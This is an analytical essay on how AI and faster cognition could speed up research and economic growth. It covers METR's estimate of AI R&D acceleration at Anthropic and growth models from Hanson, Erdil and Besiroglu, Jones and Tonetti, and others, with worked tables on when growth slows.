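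The most direct measurement is how fast the models improve. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, AI alone would have made improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

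The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. In the public version, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

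Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had also passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much.

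If METR is right, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, with σ close to 0, is hard to believe, because no amount of additional thinking could then have doubled the pace while experiments remained the limit. If σ were 1 and the weights were equal, doubling the pace would take about four times as much thinking, which is plausible for a company that uses AI so heavily.

AI research is easier to speed up than most research, however, because its experiments run on computers and often finish within days. A doubling at Anthropic therefore does not imply that research in general would speed up as much.

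The period is also too short to show whether the gain will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding of no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. But Anthropic's AI systems kept improving during that time, which added research effort and could have hidden the growing difficulty of finding ideas. After a speed-up in thinking, people would not keep getting faster, so the slowdown would show within a few years.

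## Working out when growth slows, and when it would not

More machines and better technology both raise output for decades after a speed-up. Better technology also makes further machines worth buying, so we have to model both together to find out when growth slows.

### One path for the example economy

The simplest version speeds up all labour and all research tenfold, sets σ to 1 and leaves out every delay. Firms keep investing the same fraction of output as before. Then

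growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × (growth of technology + growth of population)

Just after the first jump, capital grows by 27% a year, technology by 20% and population by 1%, so output grows by about 23%.

| Years after the speed-up | Growth from capital | Growth from technology and population | Total growth per year | Output compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 points | 12.6 points | 23% | 4.0 times |
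| 5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8% | 10.2 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.7% | 15.8 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.4% | 19.7 |
| End point | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3% | 21.5 |

The two parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The old path itself grows more than fourfold in 50 years, so by then the economy is nearly 90 times its original size.

The end point equals the tenfold rise from adding machines multiplied by the 2.15-fold gain in technology, as it should. Before then, multiplying the two separate paths gives too high a figure, because firms have not yet bought all the machines that the newest technology calls for. In the tenth year, the product is 6.6 × 1.72, or 11.4, but the correct figure is 10.2. Adding the growth rates also gives too high a figure. Machines alone gave growth of 12.5%, and faster research adds 18 points to the growth of technology, but only 60% of that increase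 reaches output at once, so the total is 23%, not 30.5%.

The most serious mistake is to assume that the first year's growth rate will continue. If growth stayed at 23%, output would rise 177-fold in the 25 years after the first jump, whereas on this path it rises about eightfold.

The path illustrates growth without frictions and is not a forecast. It assumes that builders also move their hands ten times faster, laboratory research requires only thought, and factories open the day a firm pays for them.

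### Putting the friction back

The next table shows output compared with the old path under less generous assumptions. The middle two columns change only σ in the production of goods. In the last column, only desk-based thinking speeds up, σ is 0.5, half of the desk workers have already moved to physical jobs, and laboratories need equipment as well as thought.

| Years after the speed-up | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | Desk-based thinking only |
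|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 15.8 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| End point | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 4.6 |

With a low σ, the transition takes longer, but its endpoint is no lower. At σ = 0.3, growth starts at only 7% a year but is still about 6% after 50 years. Machines are so scarce in this case that better technology adds almost nothing to output for the first 25 years.

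Impatience lowers the end point because people stop adding machines sooner. If they discount the future entirely by subjective time, the end point falls from 21.5 to 13.6 times the old path at σ = 1, and from 4.6 to about 3 times in the last column.

Construction delays mostly change the early years and don't affect the end point. With a one-year wait between paying for a factory and opening it, growth at σ = 1 starts at 14% instead of 23%, because only technology can speed up in the first year. After ten years, output is 9.6 times what it would have been on the old path, instead of 10.2 times.

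The last column is the most believable of the four. Growth there starts at about 7%, stays above 5% for about 17 years, and is 3.6% after 50 years. These rates are high for a rich country, but West Germany and Japan grew at similar rates after World War II.

### Why growth slows

Four separate things slow growth, and they work at different speeds.

| Cause | Time it takes | Sign that it has happened |
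|---|---|---|
| Workers and methods have adjusted | About 5 years | Desk work and physical work pay the same again |
| Capital has caught up | The gap halves every 14 years at σ = 1, and more slowly at lower σ | The return on capital is back near 4% |
| Ideas have become harder to find | The gap halves every 12 years | Each improvement takes ten times the effort it would have taken on the old path |
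| Slow tasks take more of people's spending | Partly at once, then over generations | Slow work keeps getting more expensive relative to fast work |

The first cause plays no part in the frictionless path, because nobody needs to change jobs when σ is 1.

The gap in capital closes at a yearly rate equal to the labour share times the sum of depreciation and normal growth, which is 0.6 × 8%, or 4.8%. The gap in research, between the tenfold effort researchers now supply and the extra difficulty they have met so far, closes at β times the normal growth rate of technology, which is 3 × 2%, or 6% a year. If β were only 1.2, the research gap would take 29 years to halve, so progress would slow much later.

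The signs in the table help tell the causes apart. A drop in growth doesn't necessarily mean that the speed-up is nearly over. In the tenth year of the frictionless path, growth has already dropped by two thirds, but capital still earns about 15% a year after depreciation, so firms have good reason to keep building.

#### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians, for as many minutes, as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise take jobs in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is *Baumol's cost disease*. If people won't do without the slow work, it takes a growing share of their spending, and the economy's growth moves towards the growth rate of its slowest parts:

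growth of productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of spending × growth of productivity in that task)

Suppose desk work makes up a third of spending and its productivity grows by 4% a year, while productivity in everything else grows by 1%. Overall productivity then grows by 2% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the ratio of spending on desk work to spending on everything else halves in about 46 years, and overall productivity growth falls to 1.6%.

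A cognition speed-up shifts spending much more abruptly. At σ = 0.5, thinking ten times faster immediately cuts the share of spending that goes to desk work from 33% to 5%. Doubling the speed of thought would have raised output by 20% before the speed-up, but a further doubling afterward raises it by only 2.4%.

The same shift means growth may not return to 3%. With a 5% share for desk work, productivity growth in this example drops from 2% to 1.1%. Once workers have moved and machines have arrived, the desk share recovers to 17% and productivity growth to 1.5%. This problem doesn't arise in the tables above because they are based on technology improving every task equally. If desk work has been the fastest-improving part of the economy, a speed-up could leave long-run growth slightly lower than before, although output would be much higher.

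Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme version, in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people keep the other 5%. Output rises 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

### Speeding up again and again

All four causes apply to a one-time speed-up, so growth could stay high if the speed-up were repeated. If σ were 1 and all labour sped up another tenfold every decade, in both thought and movement, the example economy would eventually grow by about 34% a year.

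Whether growth slows depends heavily on σ. When only desk-based thinking speeds up and σ is 0.5, the first tenfold speed-up raises output by 43%, the second by 4.5% and the third by less than half a per cent. Speeding up all labour helps more, but the supply of machines still limits growth. At the old saving rate, no amount of labour could raise growth above 15% a year at σ = 0.5, or above 7% at σ = 0.3. For repeated speed-ups to keep raising growth, they would have to come with higher saving or with machines that take less equipment to make.

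### Workers who can be copied

Growth from investment ends in the example economy because firms can buy machines but not people. If firms could also manufacture workers, they could increase both inputs together and growth would not have to slow.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by emulations, which are human brains copied onto computers. He expects it to double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger each year. On The Jim Rutt Show, he compared this with today's economy, which doubles every 15 years, and attributed the difference to how slowly people can increase their numbers.

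Hanson forecasts faster growth than any of the other writers, mainly because factories can make labour as quickly as they make other equipment. Stronger competition and the greater importance of computers also contribute. He does not attribute the growth to the speed of the emulations, and he considers it a myth that fast minds would speed the economy up very much. His answer to Grace's question is therefore fairly pessimistic.

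He bases his monthly doubling on two estimates. One is how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods. The other extends a historical pattern in which farming societies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies grew faster still. He also assumes that emulations are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that wages fall close to the cost of running the hardware.

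Econlib (2016) objected that Hanson had nothing like the evidence such an extraordinary claim requires. The historical pattern has only three eras, which is very little to extrapolate from. The estimate from factories is easier to test. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that with free labour and today's methods, American industry could double in 1.1 years, or in half a year if no plant ever stopped. Even the second figure is six times slower than Hanson's monthly doubling. A machine shop may well produce its own weight in parts within weeks, but an economy also has to reproduce the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the shop. Hanson's figure therefore requires much faster production methods as well as copied workers.

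Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) describes two modes of growth. In the slow mode, people invest until returns fall to the rate set by their impatience. In the fast mode, returns stay so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. A cognition speed-up would leave the economy in the slow mode, because the high returns after the first jump do not last.

#### When growth explodes

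Economists use "explosive growth" in two senses. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth of at least 30% a year. In many models, it means instead that the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger, so that output becomes infinite on a particular date. Nobody expects infinite output, so the model must stop being a good description of the economy by that date.

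Erdil and Besiroglu derive a simple condition for the second kind. Let c be the share of income that goes to inputs which firms can increase by investing. If society pays for research out of output, growth keeps accelerating when

c + λ/β > 1

The ratio λ/β measures how much technology people get for additional research effort. An estimate based on Bloom's data is 0.32. In the example economy, firms can increase only capital, so c is 0.4 and the sum c + λ/β is 0.72. Because this is below 1, growth settles down. Thinking ten times faster changes neither number, so even a very large speed-up produces only a temporary boom. If firms could copy workers, c would rise to 1 and the sum to 1.32, and growth would accelerate. Land with a 10% share of income would lower the sum to 1.22, still well above 1. But if σ were below 1, land's share would rise as other inputs became plentiful, which could eventually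 stop the acceleration.

The condition already allows for the sharp fall in research productivity, which is why λ/β is as low as 0.32. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises that fall as an objection to forecasts in which research speeds up further research. The objection would succeed if research became much harder in future than Bloom's data imply, or if inputs that nobody can increase earned more than about a third of income.

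Erdil and Besiroglu also show that copied workers could bring 30% growth without any improvement in technology. The growth rate then depends on the cost of a digital worker who does as much as an average American. They put this cost at $15,000, using the hardware prices of the time and an estimate that a human brain does 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year if the economy invests a fifth of its output, which many countries already do.

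The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $50,000, the economy would have to invest 46% of its output, and at $150,000, all of it. Long delays in investment reduce growth only slightly. One estimate puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The main reasons for doubt include regulation and shortages of inputs such as land and energy.

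Limits on parallel research, which λ measures, are a disadvantage for copies but not for fast thinkers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that these limits might postpone an explosion. They slow growth in an economy of copies but do not necessarily stop it, because firms can keep adding copies.

### Machines that take over the slow tasks

Growth could also stay high if machines took over the work that holds everything else back. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares invention to an assembly line on which every task is essential. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them help with the rest. But each remaining task also becomes 1% harder, so the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. For growth to rise above that, machines must take over tasks much faster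 or take over all of them.

Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the paper with Erdil, expects both. Past automation replaced small pieces of work and required engineers to redesign everything around each machine. One AI system could take over many tasks at once. He also expects investors to pay for automating whichever tasks become bottlenecks. Clancy replies that investors have always had this incentive. Research spending has risen enormously over the past century without a comparable rise in growth.

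Besiroglu and Clancy discussed whether AI that could do most or all of what people do would lead to growth at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10 to 20%. They agree about what would cause such growth, and differ mostly about how quickly the last tasks will be automated.

#### The simulations by Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti quantify this disagreement with a model in which new ideas make machines better at every task, so firms automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for research that leads to more automation. They run the model at σ = 0.3 with two speeds of progress.

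| | Machines improve as in US business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Explosion | None for at least 75 years | Around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

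In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady growth. Whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever hardly matters for the first 75 years in that simulation, but it matters a great deal in the faster one. The estimates have changed between versions. The gain by 2060 was 19% in the January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti and 15% in Jones's slides from May, which also showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation.

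Φ (phi) plays the same role as the sum in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, growth per person settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives economic growth of 19% a year in the very long run, and a Φ of 0.90 gives 9%. The slower simulation is therefore close to the threshold at which growth would no longer level off. Its growth looks moderate mainly because the economy takes centuries to approach its long-run rate.

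Φ depends mostly on the *automation rate*, the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

The 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − σ), so weak links reduce Φ as well as slowing the approach to an explosion. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and 4% gives about 2, which makes the automation rate the most important number in the model. It is also one of the least certain. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, which they call a "heroic measurement".

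#### What the critics dispute

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks equally, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Its parameters come from decades in which machines could not help much with thinking, and AI may make research more effective by directing effort better and recombining earlier work.

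Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. This would change the results most, because the slow growth of human labour would no longer limit growth in the simulations. It would add Erdil and Besiroglu's central assumption to Jones and Tonetti's model. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

Another objection is that a low σ restrains growth only while people still do some of the essential work, which robots could take over. If general-purpose robots could do ordinary manual jobs by about 2030, the remaining weak links would be things like energy, and growth of 30% by 2040 would no longer seem strange. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones uses self-driving cars to show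 how long the last steps take, since an important early race was held more than 20 years ago, in 2005. This disagreement is about when robots will be able to do such work, which economic theory can't settle.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of what Coey asked for. It models several research sectors that help one another, so that better software can speed up hardware research and vice versa. In a second loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes in this model if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

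In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and reach an explosion within six years. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation takes about 40 years. Much of the difference comes from treating software research as a separate sector, which machines can take over completely while the rest of the economy has barely changed. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion as long as automation advances fast enough, so the result again depends on the assumed speed of automation.

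The physical part of the economy would probably follow more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. Building a robot factory also takes much longer than starting more copies of a program.

#### Faster thinking without new abilities

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. The model separates speed from ability in a way that fits a cognition speed-up. *Efficiency* is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can already perform, and *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability each double more than once when the total amount of past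 research doubles.

Better efficiency and better capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually hold everything up, while if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but efficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

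Thinking ten times faster would be a single large gain in efficiency. People would finish the same tasks sooner but would not become capable of new ones, so this reasoning also implies that the boom must end.

Growth would slow unless the fast thinkers built machines to do the slow tasks. If only desk-based thinking speeds up, technology after 25 years is 1.43 times as good as on the old path, or about 18 years ahead. A robot builder that engineers would otherwise have finished in year 43 could be ready in year 25. Firms might have less reason to automate desk work, because a clerk who works ten times faster for the same pay cancels out 64 years of machine progress at 3.6% a year. But for growth to stay high, machines mostly need to take over physical tasks, and faster engineers would make that happen sooner.
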